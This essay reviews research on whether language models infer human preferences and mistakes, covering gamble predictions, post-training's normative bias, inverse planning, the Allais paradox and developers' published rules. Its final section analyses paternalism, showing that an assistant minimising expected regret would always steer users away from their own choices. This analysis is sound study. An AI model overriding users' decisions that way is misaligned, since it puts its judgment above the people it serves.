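Psychologists have spent decades asking people questions such as whether they would rather have $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The choices13k dataset holds answers to about 13,000 of these questions, each from at least 15 people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 9,831 of the questions. They asked each model what a participant would choose, and in some runs told it to reason step by step first.

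They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability). The table gives the correlations for predictions made with step-by-step reasoning. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
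|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicts that people will follow expected value far more closely than they actually do. Liu and colleagues also asked it to make the same predictions about monkeys. The choices it predicted for monkeys were less rational than those it predicted for people, and closer to the choices real people make.

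All the models except the smallest still predicted people better than the expected-value rule, which scores only 0.48. So when their predictions departed from the rule, they often did so in the same direction as people. Some of the remaining error comes from the models being too certain. When the researchers repeated questions in a trial run with reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, whereas people facing the same gambles disagree. Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people from 0.60 to 0.64 but also raised its average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Certainty explains only part of the error, because the results were similar when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each gamble.

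Calling these predictions too rational assumes that rational people maximize expected value. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, which may be a mistake or may reflect a dislike of risk. The dataset records people's choices but not whether they regretted them. The experiment shows that the models underestimate how often people choose an option with a lower expected value, but it does not test whether the models can tell which of those choices are mistakes.

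Liu and colleagues used models from 2024, but later studies suggest the same conclusion. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate participants in business experiments, such as forecasting demand. On average, the models came closer to the optimal decision than people had, although they overreacted and underreacted to new data in the same circumstances as people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with built-in reasoning satisfied the axioms of rational choice more often than models without it, across model families and sizes. Some of the models' departures from rationality also differed from people's. For example, the gap between sellers and choosers in the coffee mug experiment was reversed.

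### Interpreting other people's choices

Liu and colleagues tested interpretation with an experiment that the psychologist Jern and others had run on people. Participants see 47 choices that someone else made between groups of sweets. They rank the choices by how strongly each suggests that the chooser likes a particular sweet, X. In another version, electric shocks replace the sweets.

Boltzmann rationality and Bayes' rule together rank choices by how strongly they suggest that the chooser values the item taken. Suppose each sweet is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to the chooser, and β = 1. If sweet X was the only option, the probability that it is worth 3 stays at 50 per cent after the chooser takes it. Choosing X over one other sweet raises the probability to 69 per cent. Choosing X over a bundle of two other sweets raises it to 78 per cent, because the chooser gave up more.

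People's rankings of the sweets match this kind of calculation almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks; without it, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51. People's rankings of the shocks matched the calculation less closely, and GPT-4o's were closer to people's rankings than to the calculation's. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models match people's expectations of each other better than they match people's actual behaviour. They suggest training separate models for the two purposes.

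The hopeful interpretation of this agreement is that the models have acquired the human theory of mind that Armstrong and Mindermann thought a machine would need to infer people's goals. GPT-4o's rankings relied on the assumption that people choose the sweets they like, even though nobody gave it a short list of acceptable planners.

The worrying interpretation is that the models have acquired a human habit of assuming that whatever someone does is what they wanted to do. The same Boltzmann calculation that fits people's rankings so well ranks television above exercise after the ten evenings. A model with this habit would miss people's lapses, and people might not notice the error because they would make it too.

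Researchers cannot tell from the 47 choices which interpretation is right, because observers learn only what was on offer and what the chooser took, with no sign of a slip, a temptation or a false belief. With so little information, it is sensible to treat the choice as a preference. People do not always do so. When Evans and colleagues asked participants to explain a walk that ended at a donut shop, they readily mentioned ignorance and temptation. A better test would add a sign of error to some of the choices, such as a chooser who reaches for one sweet, picks up its neighbour and groans. Researchers could then check whether the models' conclusions change as much as people's do.

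Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict how others chose between the gambles in choices13k. They cite earlier work in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than they were themselves. If people would also have predicted overly rational choices here, then they share some of the models' errors about gambles, and the same tendency could explain both sets of results.

### How post-training changes predictions

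Post-training may account for some of the excess rationality, because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people often act in ways they do not approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games.

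In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value with each delay. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, even when the product is bad. The other games were price negotiations and repeated matrix games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect.

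The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then measured the probability it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject". In each pair, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. They excluded comparisons in which either model assigned too little probability to valid answers or neither predicted people well, which left 235 comparisons for the multi-round games.

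| What the models predicted | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models still won by about 5 to 1 when both models in each pair received the same plain text, so the prompt format did not cause the gap. Explicitly asking the models what a human would do did not close it.

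Post-trained models won more comparisons than base models in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but base models were far ahead from the second round onwards. The reversal seems to be due to the players' shared history, since by the second round they have had the chance to build trust, bluff and retaliate.

The lottery result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because a post-trained model can overestimate how rationally people choose between gambles and still predict their choices better than its base version does.

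### What the normative bias implies

Shapira and colleagues call the pattern a normative bias, meaning that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people endorse. They explain it with a standard result about training on human approval:

P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/τ)

P_base(x) and P_new(x) are the probabilities of response x before and after training, r(x) is its approval score, and τ controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose a base model gives a forgiving reply a probability of 40 per cent and a vengeful one 60 per cent, and the forgiving reply scores 1 point higher. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by about 7.4, raising its probability to 83 per cent. If this shift also affects the model's predictions about other people, it will expect them to be more forgiving than they are. The game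 results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The word "normative" also covers two standards here, social approval and the Nash equilibrium from game theory, which is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matrix games played once, the post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. But in the equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect, and raters who value cooperation are unlikely to approve of that. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may also reinforce textbook answers, which seems to explain this part of the pattern better than social approval does.

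A normative bias could distort goal inference by changing how a model weighs evidence. Suppose a player rejects a low offer after a series of stingy ones. The player may want the money but be retaliating, or may not care much about the deal. Suppose also that these two explanations are equally likely beforehand, and that players who want the money reject such an offer 40 per cent of the time, while indifferent players reject it 80 per cent of the time. The probability that this player wants the money is then one in three. A model that underestimates retaliation, and puts the first rate at only 10 per cent, would estimate one in nine, making it too quick to infer indifference.

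The results do not imply that post-trained models have lost their knowledge of people, since they would then do worse everywhere. Nor do they imply that base models judge mistakes better, because a model can predict that a player will angrily reject an offer without judging whether the rejection is a lapse or a matter of principle. A bias towards approved behaviour might even help a model make that judgement, because people often describe behaviour they don't approve of as a mistake. However, the approval that shapes post-training comes from people rating an assistant's answers, not from the player, who may still be glad to have rejected the offer.

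Shapira and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, and they read the models' probabilities directly, without letting the models reason first. A current commercial model that reasons before answering might behave differently. The human players' opponents were language models, although the players did not know this for certain.

### A larger collection of human responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Psych-201, a dataset of nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. The researchers measured the probability that models assigned to each participant's responses. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and did better on average in every area of psychology examined.

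The average differences were small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but they have grown. In the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people.

This seems to conflict with the finding that post-training helps to predict choices between lotteries. One reason may be that the studies score predictions differently. The measure in Binz and colleagues heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, while a correlation penalises them less. Overconfidence cannot be the only cause, though, because a post-trained model's most probable answer also matched people's responses less often than the base model's did.

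Another possible reason is that a Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, just as earlier moves are available when predicting the later rounds of a game. Base models may be better at continuing a pattern. If so, some of their advantage comes from picking up one person's habits, which helps with prediction but is weak evidence of a wider understanding of people.

In these experiments, facts about the participant, such as their age, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, added very little to a record of what they had already done. An assistant that has to find out whether its user would rather exercise may therefore gain little from a profile of the user if it already has such a record.

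The study also found that further training can improve predictions if it has a different aim. Centaur, a language model trained on an earlier collection of human responses, did better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. Such training rewards a model for reproducing both errors and sensible choices, but not for labelling the errors. Christiano's point therefore still applies, because a perfect version of Centaur would be a perfect imitator of people.

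### Similar choices from different weights

A model can also match people's choices without weighing things as people do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested this by asking 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products.

They relied on an economic theory in which a shopper uses the context to classify a purchase as a treat or a practical task, then gives more weight to quality for a treat and to price for a task. Suppose a fancy jar of jam is 2 points better than a plain one and costs 3 points more. In a farm shop, where jam feels like a treat, quality might count double, so the shopper gains 4, loses 3 and buys the fancy jar. In a convenience store, where price might count double, the fancy jar would mean a gain of 2 and a loss of 6, so the shopper buys the plain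 one.

Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the context suggested a treat, and the models were on average more than twice as likely to choose it. The researchers then varied the prices and qualities slightly to measure how much weight the models gave each. They could measure this for 10 of the models in 5 kinds of context, making 50 combinations. The models gave quality more weight and price less, as the theory predicts, in only 13 of these. In 31, only one of the weights moved in the predicted direction, and in 6 neither did.

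If each weight had moved in a random direction, about 12 or 13 combinations would have matched the theory. However, the models consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, and the researchers estimated the weights precisely, so the models were not choosing at random. When four Qwen 3 models were allowed to reason first, all four matched the theory only if the context more or less told them whether to focus on the experience or the practical trade-offs.

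An assistant would need the weights to work out what a shopper values, or what they would do if the price doubled. The choices alone would lead anyone to conclude that the models had captured how people shop. The pull model and its rivals raised the same problem for the television evenings.

Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the comparison is only as reliable as the economic theory. The test is also limited because the models were making their own choices rather than predicting a shopper's. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the context to guess what the user wanted, which might explain why the frontier models in their sample reacted to the context most strongly. That would be a simple form of goal inference.

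Even a model that matched people more closely would not identify their mistakes. One of the contexts was paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account, where the shopper would keep any unspent balance either way. Similar changes lead people to spend more on treats. Bernheim and Rangel might call the method of payment an ancillary condition, while the shopper might say that a gift card is for treats. A model could respond to the gift card exactly as people do without showing which view is right.

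### Learning one person's preferences from choices

In some experiments, a language model has to infer preferences directly. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5, Gemini and Claude the past choices of simulated investors and asked for recommendations on new choices. Each investor divides a budget between two assets. Only one asset will pay out, and each is equally likely to be the one that does.

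The investors differ in risk aversion and in disappointment aversion, which is the extra weight they give to the worse outcome. An investor with a disappointment aversion of 0 gives both outcomes equal weight. At 0.9, the highest value in the experiment, the investor gives the worse outcome about 66 per cent of the weight.

After seeing five past choices, GPT-5 came within 5 per cent of the best allocation for a typical investor. Seeing 125 choices brought no improvement on this. The researchers then worked out which preferences would best explain GPT-5's recommendations. With more data, the implied risk aversion moved towards the typical investor's true value, but the implied disappointment aversion stayed near zero. The error was small for this investor, whose true value was only 0.1, but GPT-5 failed to learn disappointment aversion across most of the range tested.

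The data contained enough information to estimate both traits over most of the range, since both Claude and standard statistical methods recovered them there. The textbook theory of rational choice assumes zero disappointment aversion, and when GPT-5 had no data it recommended whatever maximised the expected return. Its default picture of an investor thus resembles the people that the older models predicted in the gambles, and 125 choices to the contrary did not change its assumption of zero disappointment aversion.

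The simulated investors never make mistakes, because the researchers computed the best choice for each set of preferences. The experiment therefore leaves out the hard part of goal inference, which is telling mistakes from preferences. It also treats disappointment aversion as a preference, whereas Liu and colleagues describe departures from expected value as less than rational. An adviser who thought disappointment aversion was an error might welcome GPT-5's failure to learn it.

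Kim and colleagues say that others could apply their method to people with systematic biases, provided that the test compares the model's recommendations with observed choices. But a model would then score well by recommending the biased choices, so the test would be a poor measure of whether the model can help someone, though a reasonable one of whether it has learned their habits.

### Combining language models with inverse planning

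*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) comes closer to the problem of mistakes, because ignorance and obstacles sometimes lead its agents to act against their own preferences. A language model lists hypotheses about what the agent wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule. A commenter on Armstrong's essay made a similar suggestion, that a language model could serve as the error model in IRL.

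In one test, an agent starts in a room with an open Chinese restaurant. It walks on until it can see a Japanese restaurant, finds that restaurant closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Given 20 hypotheses, the combined method with GPT-4o assigned this one a probability of 48 per cent. GPT-4o alone assigned it about 1 per cent when asked directly and 12 per cent when prompted to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent still turned back, the combined method's figure correctly fell to 0.3 per cent.

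The method also did well on a published set of questions about people looking for objects in a flat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the person's goal, including cases where the person had a false belief about where things were or had just updated their belief.

| | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
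| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4 with inverse planning | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

The overall score is close to people's, but the score on false-belief questions is 30 points lower and barely better than GPT-4's own. A person with a false belief looks in the wrong place, so behaviour is most misleading about the goal in these questions. Another inverse-planning system, which used a smaller language model trained for the task, scored 68 per cent on them, so not all such methods share this weakness.

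The clearest evidence on whether language models mistake circumstances for preferences comes from a story about an office worker choosing meals. She likes Thai and Indian food, but on three occasions out of four she eats something else because of illness or what is available. The language model alone assigned 62 per cent probability to hypotheses that she liked plain or comforting food and only 5 per cent to her real tastes. The combined method raised the latter to 37 per cent.

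The combined method used the language model's own estimates of how likely each meal was, so the relevant knowledge was already in the model, but the direct question did not bring it out. This supports both interpretations of the agreement over sweets. The model could account for circumstances when the method made it evaluate each hypothesis separately, but by default it took choices at face value.

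This was one invented story, however, and the office worker was another language model playing a part the researchers had written. Gelpí and colleagues also used language models from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Newer models often reason before they answer, so the gap between direct and structured questions may have narrowed. In the restaurant tests, the researchers compared the method with a calculation they called optimal, which assumed that agents move at random 1 per cent of the time. They chose that figure themselves and had no human answers for the same task.

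Language models may be useful for suggesting explanations even if their conclusions are unreliable. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that two options can differ in thousands of ways, most of them irrelevant to why someone chose one. It reports that language models, when asked to explain a choice in words, reliably name reasons that make sense for that kind of choice. This supports the claim that they have learned a good deal about what people care about. However, a sensible explanation may not be the person's own reason. The tests also use mistakes that nobody would dispute, such as treating soup eaten while ill as strong evidence of a love of soup. People do disagree about other cases, such as whether watching a third episode in a row is a mistake.

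### Predicting a person's later verdict

None of these studies checks a model's predictions against what people later say about their own choices. Researchers could do this by asking volunteers to record for a month how they spend their evenings, what they eat and what they buy, with short notes on the circumstances. The researchers would then give the records to several language models and store each model's estimate of the probability that the volunteer would later call a given choice a mistake.

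Three months later, the volunteers would review each choice, given its results and the best arguments on both sides. They would say whether it was a mistake, with "undecided" as an option. Half would receive the material in a different order, and all would answer again a few weeks later, to show how much their verdicts depend on the order of the material and when they are asked.

The models would need to beat simple forecasts. If volunteers call 20 per cent of their choices mistakes, someone who answers "20 per cent" every time has an average squared error of 0.16. Forecasts from a close friend, from the volunteer when making the choice, and from a Boltzmann model that treats frequent choices as preferences would be harder to beat. The most informative cases would be things that volunteers do often and later reject, because a model that confuses habits with values would get them wrong. Testing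 base and post-trained versions of the same models would show whether the normative bias helps or hurts.

The closest existing work helps people reach a verdict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model guides users through a dialogue about what they value. The paper starts from the premise that people seldom have ready-made preferences in new situations and often form them by reflecting. If so, talking with a language model could shape the verdict as well as reveal it. The volunteers should therefore reflect without help from the models whose forecasts are being scored. Otherwise, a model could appear accurate because it had persuaded people to agree with it.

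A model that did well would provide much better evidence for Armstrong's proposal than any correlation with people's choices between gambles or sweets. The result would still depend on what the researchers asked. Volunteers might call a sensible purchase a mistake because the item broke after a week, so the researchers should also ask whether the choice was a mistake given what the volunteers knew at the time.

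## Whose judgments decide what counts as a mistake

People can know everything relevant to a choice and still disagree about whether they chose badly. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that show this, in which people are told every prize and probability.

### The Allais choices

The first choice is between A, which pays $1 million for certain, and B, which offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, which offers an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, which offers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Both C and D pay nothing otherwise. Many people choose A and D.

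This combination conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and tells people to choose the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at 0, since the theory leaves the zero point free. Preferring A to B means

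u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5). Preferring D to C means 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1), which is the exact opposite. No utilities satisfy both, however cautious the person is about money.

A lottery with 100 tickets shows where the conflict comes from.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
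| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The last column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D. Without it, choosing between A and B is identical to choosing between C and D. Under the theory's independence axiom, a result that two gambles share should not affect which one a person prefers, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C. Weber's *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* applies this standard and calls the reversal "nonnormative".

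That verdict depends on accepting the axiom. Someone who chooses A and D can still rank every gamble consistently, use the probabilities correctly and never take a gamble that is plainly worse than another. Allais thought rationality required no more than this. A cautious person might give up a chance of $5 million for a guarantee, then take the riskier gamble when no guarantee is available.

Defenders of the axiom can also account for the choices by describing the outcomes more finely. Going home with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be worse than going home with nothing after a long shot. Suppose that this regret lowers utility by r, and that u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 1.2. D is then worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11. If r is greater than 1, B's value of 1.01 − 0.01r is less than A's value of 1, so the choices fit the theory and the person has made no mistake.

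Another observer could leave out regret and say the person is biased towards certainty, which makes A look slightly better than it is. Both accounts predict that the person will choose A and D, just as the two accounts of the television evenings predicted the same behaviour. To decide between them, somebody has to judge whether regret is part of what the person cares about or a distortion of it.

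### Arguing the point with participants

Leonard Savage, who had built one version of the theory, made the Allais choices when Allais put a similar pair to him in Paris in 1952. He later laid the gambles out as numbered tickets, changed his choice between C and D, and concluded that he had corrected an error. The prizes and odds were the same, but the tickets drew his attention to a different comparison. In percentages, C and D offer almost the same chance of winning, so the larger prize stands out. On tickets 1 to 11, C wins every time and D might lose. Savage trusted the ticket comparison, but he had no proof that everyone else should.

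In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether his argument would persuade other people. Of their 29 participants, 17 made the Allais choices. Those 17 read a case for the axiom by a fictional Dr S, while the rest read a case for the Allais choices by a fictional Dr A. When everyone chose again, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A changed slightly more minds than Dr S. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the two arguments before choosing. They tended to rate the Allais argument higher, but their choices mostly followed the axiom.

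These choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few to show which argument is more persuasive. Experimenters have since repeated the first test with 147 people and real money, though the prizes were much smaller.

| | Before the argument | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the axiom | 87 | 86 |
| Broke the axiom | 60 | 61 |

The totals barely changed, but 65 people switched sides. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 then broke it, 31 of them by making the Allais choices, A and D. Before reading the arguments, people who broke the axiom were about as likely to choose B and C as A and D. Afterwards, 50 chose A and D and only 11 chose B and C, which nobody had defended.

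The case for the axiom led 53 per cent of its readers to switch, while Allais's case led 36 per cent to switch. If participants had switched just to please the experimenters, the two arguments should have been equally effective, so the reasons themselves seem to have mattered. Still, if an assistant had asked these people whether they had made a mistake, many of them would have answered differently depending on which argument they had just read.

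In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead began by asking participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that rewarded honest answers. They then gave them gambles on which they might break those axioms. For the axiom tested by the Allais choices, 83 per cent wanted to follow it, and three quarters of those people broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34 per cent changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking it is usually a mistake by people's own standards, though about half of those in conflict kept both the axiom and the choices that broke it.

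Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design favoured the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck had presented the axioms alongside deliberately implausible rules, which may have made the axioms look better, and had let people revise only if they endorsed an axiom and then broke it. The new experiment dropped the implausible rules, let all 237 participants reconsider everything, and used gambles where people might have a reason to choose "wrongly", such as avoiding regret.

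Herweg and colleagues called a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. By this test, about 70 per cent of the clear violations were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. People who had endorsed an axiom at the start were no less likely to break it than people who had not (41 per cent against 39 per cent).

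Even the least controversial axiom gave a mixed result. It requires people to avoid any gamble that another one dominates, meaning that the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amount. One of the choices was:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

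Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the first pays 36 cents more on average. But one time in five, someone who takes the first gamble will get nothing and see that the second would have paid €30. In the experiment, 83 per cent of participants endorsed the axiom and 52 per cent broke it at least once. About half of the clear violations were mistakes, and the rest were intentional choices.

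The 70 per cent figure comes from gambles chosen partly because regret could justify a violation, so it is a poor estimate for decisions in general. Both experiments also measured endorsement by asking whether people wanted a rule to choose for them. Someone might accept the rule and still prefer to make their own decisions.

### Judgments that vary between cultures and within one person

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller on how people explain behaviour. Miller found that American adults referred more to the person's general character, while Hindu adults in India referred more to the situation. She attributed this to different cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in reasoning ability, experience or information.

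An observer who looks for character may decide that the person on the sofa likes television, while one who looks at the situation is more likely to notice the sofa and the next episode starting automatically. However, Miller asked for explanations, not judgments about mistakes. Two people could explain the evenings differently and still agree that the person would be better off exercising.

People tend to notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on this blind spot, and on how the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. An assistant that relied only on its user's judgments would probably miss some of the user's mistakes. An outsider may catch them but has blind spots too, and knows less about what the user cares about.

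The way a question is asked can even reverse the answer. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. A person may choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 25 per cent chance of $40 but put a higher price on the second bet, because thinking about a price draws attention to the $40. The reversals occurred whether people were buying or selling, and whether or not they played the bets for real money.

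The inconsistency can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at $8 and the riskier one at $10. A trader buys the safer bet from them for $8 and sells them the riskier one for $10. The trader then offers to swap the safer bet back for the riskier one, and they accept. They now hold the bet they started with and are $2 poorer. This is a good reason to think something has gone wrong, but it does not show whether the choice or the prices were mistaken.

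### Who supplies the judgment

A researcher who writes an error model by hand decides what counts as a mistake. In their simulation of a video service, for example, Gorman and Armstrong counted a video's storyline as something viewers value and its cliffhangers as tricks that exploit viewers. This is sensible for viewers who resent being kept up late. But a fan of thrillers might reasonably count the cliffhangers as part of the storyline, and then some of what Gorman and Armstrong counted as harm would be enjoyment.

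Researchers can let other people decide what counts as a mistake, but they still choose which people. Allais proposed learning what rationality requires by observing the choices of people whom everyone considers rational. He put his questions mainly to decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school. Critics mocked the assumption that academic success identifies rational people, and a different group might have given different answers.

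A language model's judgments about what counts as a mistake come first from the millions of people who wrote its training text. These writers are not a representative sample of humanity, since some groups and languages produce far more internet text than others. Raters then shift the model's judgments by approving some answers over others, and the developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions.

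In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and political party. The typical gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only a little.

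Those models are now several generations old, and later work also casts doubt on the method. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's apparent cultural values could change with the format of the questions. Its agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. A single survey score may therefore reflect the survey's design more than the model's values. A model whose standards depend on the wording of a question will also judge users' mistakes inconsistently.

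Opinions on public issues are only indirect evidence about judgments of what counts as a mistake. A model could share the politics of one group and still recognise a slip of the tongue or a broken resolution as well as anyone. The risk is greater when people's values affect what they call a mistake, as with leaving a career to care for a parent or giving a tenth of one's income to a church. To test this, researchers would need to collect verdicts on such cases from many groups and compare them with the models'.

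Commercial developers also decide which behaviour their systems learn from. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix held a competition to predict the ratings customers gave to films, but later found that what customers watched was more useful for its business. It began recommending films to increase viewing, and eventually to keep subscribers. A customer may give a documentary five stars and spend the evening watching a sitcom. A system trained on ratings would treat the documentary as the better guide to what the customer wants, while one trained on viewing would favour the sitcom. The company can choose between these systems without discussing whether the rating or the viewing was the mistake.

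### Rules that developers write

Some developers state their judgments openly. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. Anthropic also warns against technology that serves people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests.

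Under Anthropic's constitution, it is acceptable for a person to rely on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but a person who has said they want to improve as a programmer may need a different kind of help.

In the 2025 editions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI lists maximising users' autonomy among its aims and tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. So both companies want their assistants to accept most of a user's decisions without assuming that whatever pleases the user at the moment is good for them.

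Neither position requires a general theory of error. In the television example, an assistant could recommend a series when asked for one, and mention exercise if the user had previously asked for help getting fit. That earlier request would be its reason for treating another evening of television as a possible mistake.

Cases where the user has said nothing are harder. The assistant then has to predict what they would endorse on reflection, using judgments it learned from writers and raters. A rule that appeals to the user's standards can therefore end up applying other people's. The prediction is also hard to check, since most users will never do that reflection.

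Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders object to them. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI reported that the respondents largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The survey gave the public some influence, but OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

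### Deferring to a person's own standards

There is a strong case for letting users decide what counts as their own mistakes, because they live with the consequences and know things about their circumstances that an assistant does not. Deferring to users does not mean approving of everything they do, since people often fall short of their own standards. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, already considers smoking a lapse.

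Since people's verdicts can change with the framing, an assistant might act only on the stable ones. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options by choices that never conflict. In the experiment, 82 of the 147 people stayed on the same side of the axiom after reading an argument against their position, so a little over half had a stable verdict. They had faced only one challenge, and more arguments and more ways of presenting the gambles would probably have reduced that number.

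Reflection sometimes shifts people's verdicts in a consistent direction, however. Herweg and colleagues review several experiments in which people who reconsidered their choices generally moved towards expected utility theory. In one, people chose between the same gambles under two descriptions, then saw both descriptions together. On average, they revised their choices to agree with the axiom. Showing both descriptions seems fairer than picking one, and the revisions suggest that at least some of the original inconsistencies were mistakes by people's own standards.

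But consistency does not determine what a person values. Someone who chose A and D can satisfy the axiom by making the more cautious switch from D to C, as Savage did, or the bolder switch from A to B. An assistant could not work out which gamble to recommend just from the fact that the pair contained a mistake. It would have to ask the user, and the answer might depend on whether it described the gambles with percentages or tickets.

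### Paternalism and the cost of avoiding it

An assistant is paternalistic if it steers people away from what they choose because it thinks they would be better off. The television example shows how easily a system that maximises an inferred reward can become paternalistic. Suppose the assistant assigns probability m to the pull of 2 being real, in which case the person values exercise more. If it steers them to exercise every evening, the expected regret is 1.39 × (1 − m). If it steers them to television, the expected regret is 0.61 × m. Exercise has the lower expected regret only if m is above about 0.69.

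Leaving the person alone is never the best option in this calculation. They watch television on 8 evenings out of 10, so their expected regret is 0.8 times the television figure plus 0.2 times the exercise figure. A weighted average of two different numbers is always higher than the smaller one. An assistant that only minimised expected regret would therefore always take over, even when it was very unsure which activity the person preferred.

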